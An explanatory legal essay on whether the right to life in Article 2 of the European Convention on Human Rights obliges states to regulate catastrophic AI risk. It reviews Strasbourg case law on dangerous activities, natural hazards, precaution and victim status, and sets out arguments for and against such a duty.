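# The right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights as a ground for regulating AI risk

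## What Article 2 requires states to do

The right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from taking them. Some lawyers and advocates argue that this duty already requires European governments to regulate artificial intelligence that could kill very large numbers of people, whether through misuse or because humans lose control of it. No known court case has raised or decided this argument. Its supporters build on cases about older dangers, above all a 1998 judgment about a schoolteacher who shot a pupil's father and a 2004 judgment about an explosion at a rubbish tip.

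Governments signed the Convention in Rome in 1950, and it now binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom and every EU state. The United States is not a party. People who believe a state has breached their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ("the Court"), which decides whether there was a breach and may award compensation. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel of judges, hears the most important cases and decided both of those just mentioned.

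### From "protected by law" to a duty to act

Article 2 opens with "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." It then bans intentional killing, with a short list of exceptions. The Court reads the opening sentence as imposing positive obligations, which are duties on the state to act to protect a right.

The European Court of Human Rights gave an early statement of that reading in *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998). The applicant's father was a catering assistant on Christmas Island, in the Pacific, during British nuclear tests there. She was diagnosed with leukaemia in 1970, as a small child, and complained that the state should have warned her parents about the radiation and monitored her health. The Court held that a state must "take appropriate steps to safeguard the lives of those within its jurisdiction", and asked whether Britain had done all that could have been required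 of it to protect her life from avoidable risk.

She lost. Radiation readings from the island gave officials reason to think her father had been safe, and the expert evidence did not establish that a father's exposure causes leukaemia in a child conceived later. The Court would have expected a warning only if it had appeared likely, in the late 1960s, that his exposure might have created a real risk to her health. It would not fault Britain for failing to act on an "unsubstantiated link". So from the start, the duty has depended on the evidence the state had at the time.

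The registry of the European Court of Human Rights summarises the case law in its *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which does not bind the judges. The guide divides the positive obligation into a framework duty and an operational duty. The framework duty requires states to have laws, licensing, supervision and enforcement that protect the public from threats to life. The operational duty requires them to take practical steps against a particular threat that the authorities know of or ought to know of. Article 2 also obliges states to investigate deaths.

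### Osman and the operational duty

The events behind the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) began in 1986, when the headmaster of a London school noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Paget-Lewis photographed Ahmet, gave him money and followed one of the boy's friends home. Obscene graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and their files disappeared from the school office. In April 1987 Paget-Lewis legally changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. School staff met the police five times that spring, and the headmaster wrote to the education authority that the teacher might be a threat to Ahmet's safety. The authority's psychiatrist examined Paget-Lewis and found personality problems but no mental illness.

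Over the following months someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car's tyres, smashed its windscreen and poured engine oil and paraffin outside their home. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van carrying Ahmet's friend. According to the van's driver, Paget-Lewis said he was not worried, "because in a few months I'll be doing life". Police went to arrest him for criminal damage on 17 December, but he was out. They entered his name on the national police computer but made little other effort to trace him. In January he stole a shotgun. On 7 March 1988 he shot and killed Ahmet's father, Ali, and seriously wounded Ahmet. He then drove to the deputy headmaster's house, where he wounded him and killed his son. When he was arrested, he asked, "Why didn't you stop me before I did it".

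Before the Court, the British government accepted that Article 2 could oblige the police to protect one person from another. It argued that the state should be in breach only if it had assumed responsibility for the victim's safety and its failure amounted to gross dereliction or wilful disregard. The Court declined to require gross negligence or wilful disregard. It adopted what is now known as the Osman test, which lawyers still use as their starting point.

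The test requires that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the risk at the time. The risk must be "real and immediate", which the judgment does not define. It must threaten the life of "an identified individual or individuals" and, in the policing context of the case, arise from a third party's crimes. The authorities must also have failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk. It is enough for an applicant to show that the authorities "did not do all that could ...".

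All of this is subject to a limit. The Court wrote that the duty must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, because modern societies are difficult to police, human conduct is unpredictable and the authorities have to choose between priorities. It added that the police must respect suspects' rights while protecting potential victims.

In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the Court held by seventeen votes to three that Britain had not breached Article 2. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, had reached the same conclusion by ten votes to seven. The Court reasoned that in the spring of 1987 the police could sensibly treat the affair as a matter for the school. A psychiatrist had interviewed Paget-Lewis three times and seen no sign of a propensity to violence, so officers could hardly be expected to see one.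 The vandalism was not life-threatening, and no evidence tied him to it. If his darker remarks were aimed at anyone, it was at people other than the Osmans. The family could not identify "any decisive stage" at which the police knew or ought to have known that their lives were at real and immediate risk. The Court also doubted that searching his home or seeking his detention under mental health law "would in fact" have removed the threat, a stricter standard than the "might" in its own test.

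Whether a state "ought to have known" of a risk depends partly on what its officials should have been looking for. Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, distinguishes actual knowledge from putative knowledge, which a court imputes to a state, and argues that any finding of state knowledge involves a normative assessment. Osman supports her view, because the judges had to decide how alarmed a competent officer should have been by a change of name and broken windows, and they accepted that the officers could rely on the psychiatrist.

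Later judgments changed the test in ways that matter for any large and diffuse danger. In Kurt v. Austria (2021), the Grand Chamber made risk assessment an integral part of the operational duty, so judges now examine how well the authorities evaluated a threat as well as what they did about it. The Court also cautioned against hindsight and confirmed that the duty is one of means, so a state that responds properly to a known risk does not breach Article 2 because its measures fail. The Court has also loosened the requirement of an identified victim. According to its guide, it has applied the Osman principles to the general protection of society, for instance where prisoners on leave committed murder and where terrorists took hostages on a large scale. Stoyanova lists the immediacy of the risk among the elements that the Court has modified since 1998.

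Despite this, the results are still hard to predict. Briggs (2022), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?*, compared how the Strasbourg and British courts interpret the operational duty and found a persistent inconsistency: judges champion Article 2 as a fundamental right, but what he calls a "restrictive triage" undermines the duty in practice.

### Öneryıldız and dangerous activities

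In *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights extended Article 2 from policing to the regulation of industry. From the early 1970s, several districts of Istanbul dumped household waste on a slope in Ümraniye. The surrounding land was empty at first, but over the years people built unauthorised homes there, forming a slum at the foot of the refuse.

In April 1991 the Ümraniye district council, which was preparing to sue the city, asked a court to appoint experts to inspect the tip. Their report of 7 May 1991 found that the tip breached the waste regulations and could explode. Rotting refuse gives off methane, which can explode when mixed with air in a certain proportion, and the tip had no system to collect or burn the gas. The experts wrote "May God preserve us," because the damage could be very substantial with homes so close. The councils responsible had the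 report by 27 May, and the prime minister's environment office urged them to fix the problems. Three of the councils instead applied to have the report set aside, then let their applications lapse. When the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court in August 1992 to close the tip temporarily, the city council opposed the request.

The methane exploded at around eleven in the morning on 28 April 1993, nearly two years after the report. Refuse slid down the hillside and buried about ten homes, and thirty-nine people died. Mr Öneryıldız, who had lived beside the tip with twelve close relatives, brought the case over the deaths in his family.

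The Court held that the positive obligation under Article 2 applies to "any activity, whether public or not" that may put the right to life at stake, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Turkey had argued against extending Article 2 to accidents, because merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory could then amount to a potential violation. The Court rejected this argument. It considers who ran the activity, how harmful it was and whether anyone acted deliberately when deciding if the state is responsible, but these factors do not determine whether Article 2 applies.

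The judgment sets out in some detail what states must do about dangerous activities. The state's primary duty is to have laws and an administration that effectively deter threats to life. Its regulations must fit the special features of the activity, particularly the level of potential risk to human lives, and must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. They must require everyone concerned to take practical precautions. They must also provide procedures, suited to the technical side of the activity, for identifying shortcomings and errors by those responsible. The Court particularly emphasized the public's right to information, but added that telling the residents of Ümraniye about the danger would not have excused the failure to remove it.

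After deaths, the state must open an independent and impartial investigation on its own initiative and with exemplary promptness. The investigation must be able to establish how the regulatory system failed and which officials were involved. A civil or disciplinary remedy is often enough for unintentional deaths. But if officials fully realised the likely consequences and still failed to use their powers against a dangerous activity, the absence of criminal charges may itself breach Article 2. Turkey acted quickly after the explosion, but a criminal court gave the two mayors only suspended fines worth about €9.70 for negligence in their duties. The Court observed that this offence had nothing to do with endangering life.

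The Court found that Turkey had failed to protect life. Safety regulations existed, but the city had opened and run the tip in breach of technical standards, and there was no coherent supervision to make the authorities act together on the risks reported to them. Officials also knew of the danger and had not done everything in their power about it. The Court rejected the government's objection that the residents had chosen to live there illegally, because the state had tolerated the settlement for years, taxed its inhabitants and charged them for public services.

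### Whether the framework duty needs an immediate risk

The Turkish authorities breached both duties at once, but the duties start at different points. A real and immediate risk triggers the operational duty. The framework duty attaches to a kind of activity, and the passage in Öneryıldız that describes it ties the content of the rules to "the level of the potential risk to human lives" without mentioning immediacy. On that wording, a state must have a licensing system and inspectors before anyone has noticed a fault in a particular plant, which makes sense because finding such faults is a large part of an inspector's job.

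Turkey disputed this, arguing that governments deal with such problems through general policy and owe no preventive measures where there is no immediate danger. The Court did not have to answer this argument directly, because it had no doubt that the danger was real and immediate. The risk of an explosion had existed long before the experts described it, and could only have grown while the tip kept operating in the same way. The danger was immediate in the sense that everything needed for the explosion was already in place, even though nobody could have predicted the date and it came almost two years after the report.

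The Court has reasoned similarly in firearms cases. In Kotilainen and Others v. Finland (2020), the police had not confiscated a gun from a student who later killed people at a school. His internet postings had cast doubt on his fitness to own a weapon but contained no specific threats. According to the guide's summary, the Court stressed the high inherent risk of firearms and concluded that the state had to maintain and rigorously apply safeguards against their dangerous use. It put more emphasis on the nature of firearms than on signs that the student was about to use his.

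An applicant who tries to enforce the duty may still have to show an immediate risk. If the applicant survived an accident, the Court applies Article 2 where the activity was dangerous by its very nature and put life at "real and imminent risk", or where the injuries were seriously life-threatening. It has used a similar threshold for complaints about climate change and, in Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy (2025), toxic waste. The Court also does not usually condemn regulations in the abstract. In Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal (2017), a hospital case, it held that a defect in the rules raises an issue under Article 2 only if it worked to the patient's detriment.

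The Court has not put it in these terms, but the most plausible reading is that states owe the framework duty even when there is no immediate risk, while a person who complains of a breach will normally need to show a death, a grave injury or a threat close to their own life. On this reading, a state can owe the duty even when no one can get a judgment about it, and much of the dispute over AI is about such cases.

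### Natural disasters and the margin of appreciation

The Court has extended the duty from hazards that a state creates or licenses, such as rubbish tips, to natural hazards such as mudslides. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned Tyrnauz, a Caucasus town of about 25,000 people that mudslides threatened almost every year. In August 1999 a mudslide badly damaged the dam that protected the town. The Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitored hazards at high altitude, called for emergency repairs and an early warning system. In January 2000 its acting director told the regional prime minister that rebuilding the dam looked unfeasible for the time being, and that observation posts to warn residents were the only way to avoid casualties. The institute asked for the posts again on 7 July, but it appears that nobody set them up. The first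 of a series of mudslides struck on 18 July, and a stronger one destroyed the dam the next afternoon. The official death toll was eight.

A Russian court had accepted that the authorities took all reasonable measures and that no one could have predicted or stopped a flow four times greater than the dam's design capacity. The European Court nevertheless found that Russia had breached Article 2 by failing to protect life and by failing to hold a proper inquiry. A disaster may be too large to stop, but that does not answer the charge that a few observers with radios could have got people out of their homes.

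In Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia (2012), a case about a reservoir flood, the Court confirmed that people who survive such an event by luck can also rely on Article 2. Under Kolyadenko and Budayeva, how much a state must do depends on the origin of the threat and how far the risk can be reduced. States would presumably have to do more about a hazard that people create and can switch off.

States can largely choose how to meet their duty. The Court calls this freedom the margin of appreciation, and it is wide in difficult social and technical spheres. A government that neglects one measure, even one that its own law prescribes, may still comply by other means. The guide lists what judges consider: whether the authorities followed domestic law, how they reached their decisions, including what studies they commissioned, and how complex the problem was. For dangerous activities, the state must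 reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum. If harm still occurs, the state is in breach only if its regulation or control was insufficient, not if the harm resulted from one person's negligence or a series of unlucky events.

The Court found against Turkey and Russia despite the margin of appreciation it allowed them. In *Öneryıldız*, it accepted that it should not substitute its own views for those of the local authorities on how best to handle Istanbul's urban problems, but noted that a gas-extraction system installed in time could have been effective without diverting resources excessively. In *Budayeva and Others v Russia*, it again acknowledged a broad margin but found that the state had not done enough. In both cases, experts had warned the authorities of the danger and proposed a remedy that cost little compared with the loss of life it was meant to prevent.

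## The case that Article 2 already requires states to regulate catastrophic AI risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the fullest argument that human rights law already requires governments to regulate AI as a threat to human survival. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* contends that the right to life imposes this duty even though experts disagree about whether the risk is real. The article draws on international law as a whole, citing Strasbourg judgments alongside UN documents, an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and rulings on the law of the sea. Only some of these bind a European government, so a lawyer using the argument under Article 2 has to know which steps the Convention can support on its own.

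### Why the duty falls on states

Private companies develop most of the leading AI systems, but human rights treaties bind only states. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to avoid causing harm, are not legally binding. The ban on arbitrary killing therefore applies mainly to AI that the state itself designs or uses. Druzin and colleagues argue that if a state lost control of such a system and humanity died out, no scientific or military aim could make the deaths proportionate, but this argument doesn't cover private laboratories.

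Article 2's positive obligation requires a state to protect people from dangers that others create. In Osman and Öneryıldız, the European Court of Human Rights already extended this obligation to what private people and businesses do, so the argument does not need to rely on law outside the Convention.

The threat also need not come from a human being. Druzin and colleagues cite the mudslides in Budayeva and a UN list of threats to life that includes disease, pollution and hunger, and conclude that the duty would cover an AI system that had escaped human control. This is plausible, and perhaps easier to defend than they suggest, because people would have built, trained and run the system before they lost control of it. A court could therefore treat the case as one about human activity.

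### From immediate risks to uncertain ones

Uncertainty is the harder problem, because the Osman test requires a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues object that this requirement would make the right to life much less useful against grave dangers whose likelihood nobody can establish. They cite Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence. The Court held that they had not shown that the plant put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. The case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but it illustrates how requiring immediacy can defeat a complaint about an unlikely disaster.

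The article proposes a broader reading, under which states must also address threats to society at large when the evidence is incomplete. In Convention case law, it relies mainly on cases about dangerous activities, including Öneryıldız and Kolyadenko. It also cites public health cases, in which the Court requires states to regulate hospitals even if no particular patient is known to be at risk.

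The scholars present this as a choice between a restrictive and a generous interpretation of one duty. But Osman governs only the operational duty, so the argument can rest on the framework duty without changing Osman. It succeeds only if developing advanced AI counts as a dangerous activity even when experts disagree about the danger.

If it does count, states would have to keep assessing the risks of AI development, and to license and supervise developers as Öneryıldız requires for other dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues add that a developer who goes ahead despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility. They also say that the state would have to investigate and prosecute after a deadly AI attack that humanity survived. They leave the design of the regulations to others.

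### The precautionary principle

The article uses the precautionary principle to argue that states have a duty to regulate even though scientists disagree about the risk. The principle's best-known formulation is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Small island states had pressed this point in the climate negotiations. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said in 1991 that his country could not wait for proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." Scientists were then less sure than they are now that humans were warming the planet.

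Druzin and colleagues argue that the same reasoning covers AI, because a government that waits for conclusive evidence of an extinction risk may get it too late to act. They note that the precautionary principle has spread from the environment to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and that it was originally meant partly to protect human life. The EU's General Court treats it as a general principle of EU law. On this view, applying it to AI is a modest extension.

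Other lawyers doubt that the principle extends that far. The article itself cites a 2007 study by the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who found that in general international law the principle was restricted to the environment. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as a general or customary rule. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making it customary law.

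The principle's demands are also unclear. The tribunal took a strong view in that 2011 opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining. It linked precaution to the ordinary duty of due diligence and held that a state fails in this duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A weaker interpretation is that precaution merely permits regulation. World Trade Organization judges, for instance, have allowed a government that restricts a product on health grounds to rely on a respected minority of scientists. The argument from the right to life needs the strong version, because the weaker one would help a state defend its AI rules against a trade complaint but would not help citizens whose government has chosen not to make any.

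Druzin and colleagues would go further and require developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the relevant information. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

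The law professor John McGinnis argues that governments should postpone regulation aimed at existential risk from AI until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while experts have reached no consensus on the risk. In reply, the article cites Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts that when people face a potential catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". This is a good answer to McGinnis as a matter of policy, but it doesn't establish that the law requires such a margin. Even the Rio Declaration refers only to cost-effective measures.

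### What comes from outside the Convention

The clearest support for a duty to address distant or uncertain threats comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors compliance with the Covenant, interpreted its right to life in General Comment 36 (2019). The Committee wrote that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that they can be in breach even if nobody dies. This wording does not require the threat to be immediate. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, explained that states need to address the causes of violations because last-minute intervention is not always possible.

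The Committee also endorsed a precautionary approach, but in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues have to generalise from that passage using the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights so that they protect people in practice. The Strasbourg court also uses this principle, but it does not settle how much evidence of a danger a state must have before it has to act.

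In Billy v. Australia (2022), inhabitants of low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Australia had done too little about climate change. The article cites the decision because the Committee was willing to consider a threat from rising seas ten to fifteen years away. But the Committee found no breach of the right to life, because that period gave Australia time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, move them. It upheld their complaint on other grounds. A government could similarly argue that if the danger from AI is years away, there is still time to regulate. One could reply that a state can relocate islanders after the sea has begun to rise, but may have no second chance once it loses control of an AI system.

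The Inter-American Court was more explicit in a 2017 advisory opinion, which stated that countries must follow the precautionary principle to protect the right to life from possible serious and irreversible environmental damage. But it was interpreting the American Convention on Human Rights, to which no European state is a party. Most European states have ratified the UN Covenant, but the Committee's general comments are not binding. Strasbourg judges may draw on any of these sources when they interpret Article 2, but they are not required to.

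An advocate of AI regulation has also used Strasbourg case law, together with General Comment 36, to argue that the United States may be violating the Covenant, which it ratified in 1992. The Committee holds that states must protect people from companies based on their territory, including people abroad whom those companies could foreseeably harm, but the United States rejects this interpretation. As evidence that the danger was foreseeable, the advocate quotes a reference to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" in the White House's 2023 update to its AI research strategy. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match or exceed people at intellectual work in general. The advocate takes the remedy, a system of licensing and supervision, from Strasbourg case law.

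The White House's sentence is useful evidence that officials knew of the concern, but weaker evidence that they thought the danger likely enough to be legally foreseeable. The advocate admits that some respected experts dismiss the danger. A case would also face practical difficulties, because the United States has not accepted individual complaints under the Covenant. Another state would have to bring the case, and the Committee could only make recommendations.

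### The weakest step under Article 2

Without the UN and Inter-American material, the argument has to rest on the dangerous-activity cases. Druzin and colleagues write that these impose a duty even where a potential threat to life has "yet to materialize". The Court's general statements can be read this way, but the facts of the cases support it less. In both Öneryıldız and Kolyadenko the disaster had already happened, so the judges knew what had gone wrong and could compare it with what the authorities had done.

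Each hazard was also specific and well understood, whereas experts disagree about whether the sequence of events feared in catastrophic AI risk can happen at all. In L.C.B., the nuclear-test case, the science was unsettled and the applicant lost.

Tătar v. Romania (2009) supports the argument more strongly. The case followed a cyanide spill at a gold-processing plant. The Court invoked the precautionary principle, citing the Rio Declaration, and held that Romania had failed to assess the plant's risks seriously or to inform the public. But it found a breach of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, so for some years a government could still argue that the precautionary principle did not apply to the right to life.

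### Toxic waste in the Land of Fires

The best reply to these objections is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). It concerned the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area of ninety municipalities and about 2.9 million inhabitants around Naples and Caserta. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and residents had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there, much of it hazardous, on mostly private land.

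The Italian authorities had known about the illegal dumping since at least 1988. In 1996 a parliamentary inquiry reported that cancer deaths had doubled in thirty-five municipalities, according to the local health authority. The next year an informer told parliament about the systematic burial of hazardous waste, but his evidence remained a state secret until 2013. Studies published in 2004 found higher cancer mortality near illegal tips and called for further research. In 2011 the US Navy issued precautions to its personnel in the area. Italy adopted its first general measure to establish the extent of the pollution in December 2013.

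Italy did not seriously dispute that the waste was dangerous, but argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, notes that earlier environmental cases under Article 2, including L.C.B., repeatedly failed on causation.

In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court did not require such proof. It asked whether there was a "real and imminent" risk, using definitions from its 2024 climate judgment, *KlimaSeniorinnen*. A risk is real if it is a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life. Imminence involves closeness in both place and time. The Court found that the applicants met this standard because they had lived for years amid pollution that was "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable". They did not have to link a specific substance to a specific disease.

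The Court then applied a precautionary approach to Article 2. Because the authorities had long known of the general risk, a lack of scientific certainty about how the pollution had affected a particular person "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty". The judges reasoned that investigating and assessing the danger is one of the most important parts of that duty. If a state could avoid the duty by pointing to gaps in the evidence, it would benefit from its own failure to investigate.

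The Court held that Italy had breached Article 2. Italy should have mapped the contamination, studied its effects on health, acted against the dumping and told residents what they needed to know, but the Court found its response slow and fragmented. Because the failures were systemic and thousands of other applicants were waiting, the Court used the pilot-judgment procedure, which allows it to tell a state how to fix a problem behind many complaints. It gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. According to Heri, this was the Court's first use of the procedure in an environmental case.

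The judgment helps the argument about AI by bringing precaution into the right to life and by showing that a state cannot excuse itself on the ground that the danger comes from many private actors. It also makes assessing the danger a duty in its own right, so a government that declined to study catastrophic AI risk could not safely cite its resulting ignorance as a defence.

But the uncertainty in *Cannavacciuolo* was about what dioxins and heavy metals had done to particular people. Everyone agreed that these substances can kill, whereas the existence of a general danger from AI is disputed. The applicants had also been exposed for decades, while an AI catastrophe would lie in the future. Heri describes the judgment as an important extension of existing doctrine rather than a revolution, and observes that it came after decades of inaction by the state.

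The judgment therefore supports a duty to investigate catastrophic AI risk better than it supports an immediate duty to license AI developers. The early studies in Campania had not proved that the waste was causing cancer, but the Court gave them weight because they raised "credible prima facie concerns" and called for more research. Serious warnings from AI scientists could have the same effect. If the state's own assessment then found a real danger to life, the case for licensing and supervision under Öneryıldız would be much stronger. This route is slower than the one Druzin and colleagues propose, but it relies less on rules from outside the Convention.

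It is too early to tell how far the Court will take the new approach. In May 2025 it decided L.F. and Others v. Italy, a case about pollution elsewhere in Campania. Ana Radina wrote on the blog Strasbourg Observers that the Court applied the precautionary principle flexibly, but she also described the "sidelining" of Article 2 in favour of Article 8.

### What the Council of Europe tells governments

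In January 2026, the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights issued guidance for officials, the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The committee notes that the Court has not yet directly addressed AI, although it has ruled on technologies that use it, such as facial recognition. It considers that established principles still apply, and that states must protect people from abuses by companies through mandatory human rights checks, effective regulation and oversight throughout the life of an AI system.

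The committee draws on some of the same cases as Druzin and his co-authors. It cites Öneryıldız for the need for procedures that identify shortcomings in a technical activity, and Tătar for the duty to warn the public. It also cites a 2008 case about police retention of DNA and fingerprints, in which the Court said that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance between its benefits and people's rights. The committee thinks the margin of appreciation could narrow significantly where AI poses serious risks to human rights.

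The Council of Europe's online guide to the general principles, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, cites Osman to support the view that states may have to take operational steps against foreseeable risks. It adds that states' positive obligations may require them to assess the risks of AI systems and consider how to address those risks. Such a duty would be close to the duty to investigate in Cannavacciuolo.

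Neither the guide nor the handbook's discussion of positive obligations and business mentions mass loss of life. The Council of Europe gives biased algorithms and opaque decisions as examples of what governments may have to prevent, and its sector chapters cover fields such as policing, border control, healthcare and education. Supporters of a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk can cite the handbook for the general rule that the Convention applies to private AI developers' activities through the state, but they will have to make their own argument that this rule extends to the risk of human extinction.

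## The case that Article 2 does not reach catastrophic AI risk

There is no known published rebuttal of Druzin and colleagues' argument, so the case against it has to be built from judgments about other dangers and from critics writing about litigation or AI policy in general. The judgments matter most. People have asked the Strasbourg institutions to act on feared catastrophes since the 1990s, and have often lost because they could not show that the danger was close enough to them personally.

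### Feared nuclear disasters

The applicants in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) lived four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg nuclear power station. In 1990 its operator asked the Swiss government to extend its licence indefinitely and to let it produce 10% more power. The neighbours submitted expert opinions that the plant had serious, irreparable defects, and asked the government to close the plant. The government rejected their objections and licensed the plant until the end of 2002. Swiss law gave them no appeal to a court, so they complained under Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair hearing. Article 6 applies only if the outcome of a dispute directly decides a person's civil rights.

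In Balmer-Schafroth, the Court held by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply, because the people living near a Swiss nuclear plant had not shown that they personally faced a serious and specific danger that was "above all, imminent". In Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland (2000), people living near another Swiss nuclear plant made a similar claim, relying on a technical report. According to a case note on Lexploria, a legal database, the Court saw no material difference between the two cases, and the report did not show a specific and imminent danger either.

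Tauira and Others v. France (1995) concerned the right to life. After President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, nineteen residents of French Polynesia complained to the European Commission of Human Rights. The Commission rejected their complaint because they did not qualify as victims. Someone could be a victim of a future risk only in exceptional circumstances, and only with convincing evidence that the harm was likely to affect them personally. European Sources Online reported that the Commission considered "mere suspicion or conjecture" insufficient and said that it was not its role to decide whether the applicants' scientific reports were valid.

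Opponents of the tests also complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), two residents of Tahiti argued that the explosions would weaken the atolls and make a catastrophic accident more likely. The Committee called this claim "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not determine whether it was correct. It rejected the complaint but repeated its view that few things threaten the right to life as gravely as nuclear weapons. A government could similarly argue that even if AI threatens humanity, no particular person has a claim. Druzin and colleagues rely on the same committee's General Comment 36, which is more generous but came more than two decades later.

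The Swiss cases are weaker precedents than they look. They concerned access to a court, and Switzerland already required a licence for every nuclear plant. Nobody asked the judges whether a state could let companies run reactors without one, which would be closer to the question about AI. Both judgments also came before Öneryıldız. In Balmer-Schafroth, Judge Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, objected that the neighbours had to prove the danger before any court would examine their evidence. He asked whether people "first have to be irradiated" before they could use a legal remedy. The authorities had given the neighbours iodine tablets in advance because an accident might leave no time to hand them out.

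Tauira is harder to distinguish. A 2025 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, citing Cannavacciuolo, argues that nuclear testing is a hazardous activity that obliges France to protect life. But the article concerns fallout from past tests, so it does not show that the Court would now accept a complaint about an accident that might happen.

### What the climate judgment requires

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland (2024) is the European Court of Human Rights' main judgment on a danger that threatens everyone. Four women and an association of older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heatwaves. According to the Court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the Grand Chamber found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had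 breached Article 8, on private and family life.

The European Court of Human Rights was much more cautious about the right to life. It held that Article 2 cannot apply in the abstract to protect the population from every possible harm arising from climate change. The risk to life must be "real and imminent", meaning that the threat is sufficiently ascertainable and close, a standard the Court later used in Cannavacciuolo. The Court had evidence that heatwaves had caused tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000, but it still found it "questionable" whether Switzerland's failures had consequences grave enough to trigger Article 2, and left the point undecided. If it was doubtful that Article 2 applied there, it is difficult to see how it could apply to an AI catastrophe that has not begun.

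Older case law supports this caution. In Brincat and Others v. Malta (2014), according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, Article 2 did not apply to former shipyard workers who had been exposed to asbestos, because their current medical conditions were not life-threatening and would not inevitably lead to cancer. The Court has accepted complaints from people who had not yet been injured, but one of them had faced a man with an axe who was trying to break down his door.

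KlimaSeniorinnen also rested on a scientific consensus. The European Court of Human Rights gave particular weight to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and noted that neither Switzerland nor the other governments taking part had challenged its findings. The Court could therefore treat it as a fact that climate change seriously threatens human rights and that states know this. A government defending an AI case would have no reason to concede the equivalent about AI, since experts disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe at all.

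All of these arguments have partial replies. The Court said it would interpret "real and imminent" in light of the grave risk that climate change becomes inevitable and irreversible, and one could say the same about losing control of AI. The Court decided the case under Article 8, but it applies largely the same principles under Article 2, including the duty to license and supervise dangerous activities, so a claimant could plead both. It also asked for "sufficiently reliable indications" rather than certainty, and relied partly on a finding about heat deaths in which the climate panel had only medium confidence.

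The most serious obstacle is the lack of a consensus that the danger exists. The Court's precautionary reasoning in Cannavacciuolo doesn't remove it, because nobody in that case doubted that toxic waste can kill. If a court did accept the danger, AI would in one respect be an easier case than climate change. The judges stressed that greenhouse gases come from countless sources, such as farming, housing and transport, which would not normally be called dangerous activities. Only a small number of companies build the most powerful AI models, so a state could regulate the danger at its source, as it does with a chemical plant.

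### Who could complain

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the public at large. Applicants must have victim status, which means that the alleged breach has affected them personally or that there is a real risk that it will. In some earlier cases, the European Court of Human Rights accepted complaints from anyone in a class of people with a legitimate personal interest in ending a situation. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court refused to apply this approach to climate change because it "could cover virtually anybody".

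Under the Court's test, individuals must be exposed to the effects of climate change with high intensity and have a pressing need for individual protection. The Court described this threshold as "especially high", and none of the four women met it. Three had described how heatwaves affected their health, but the judges thought they could cope by using measures available in Switzerland or taking reasonable precautions. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

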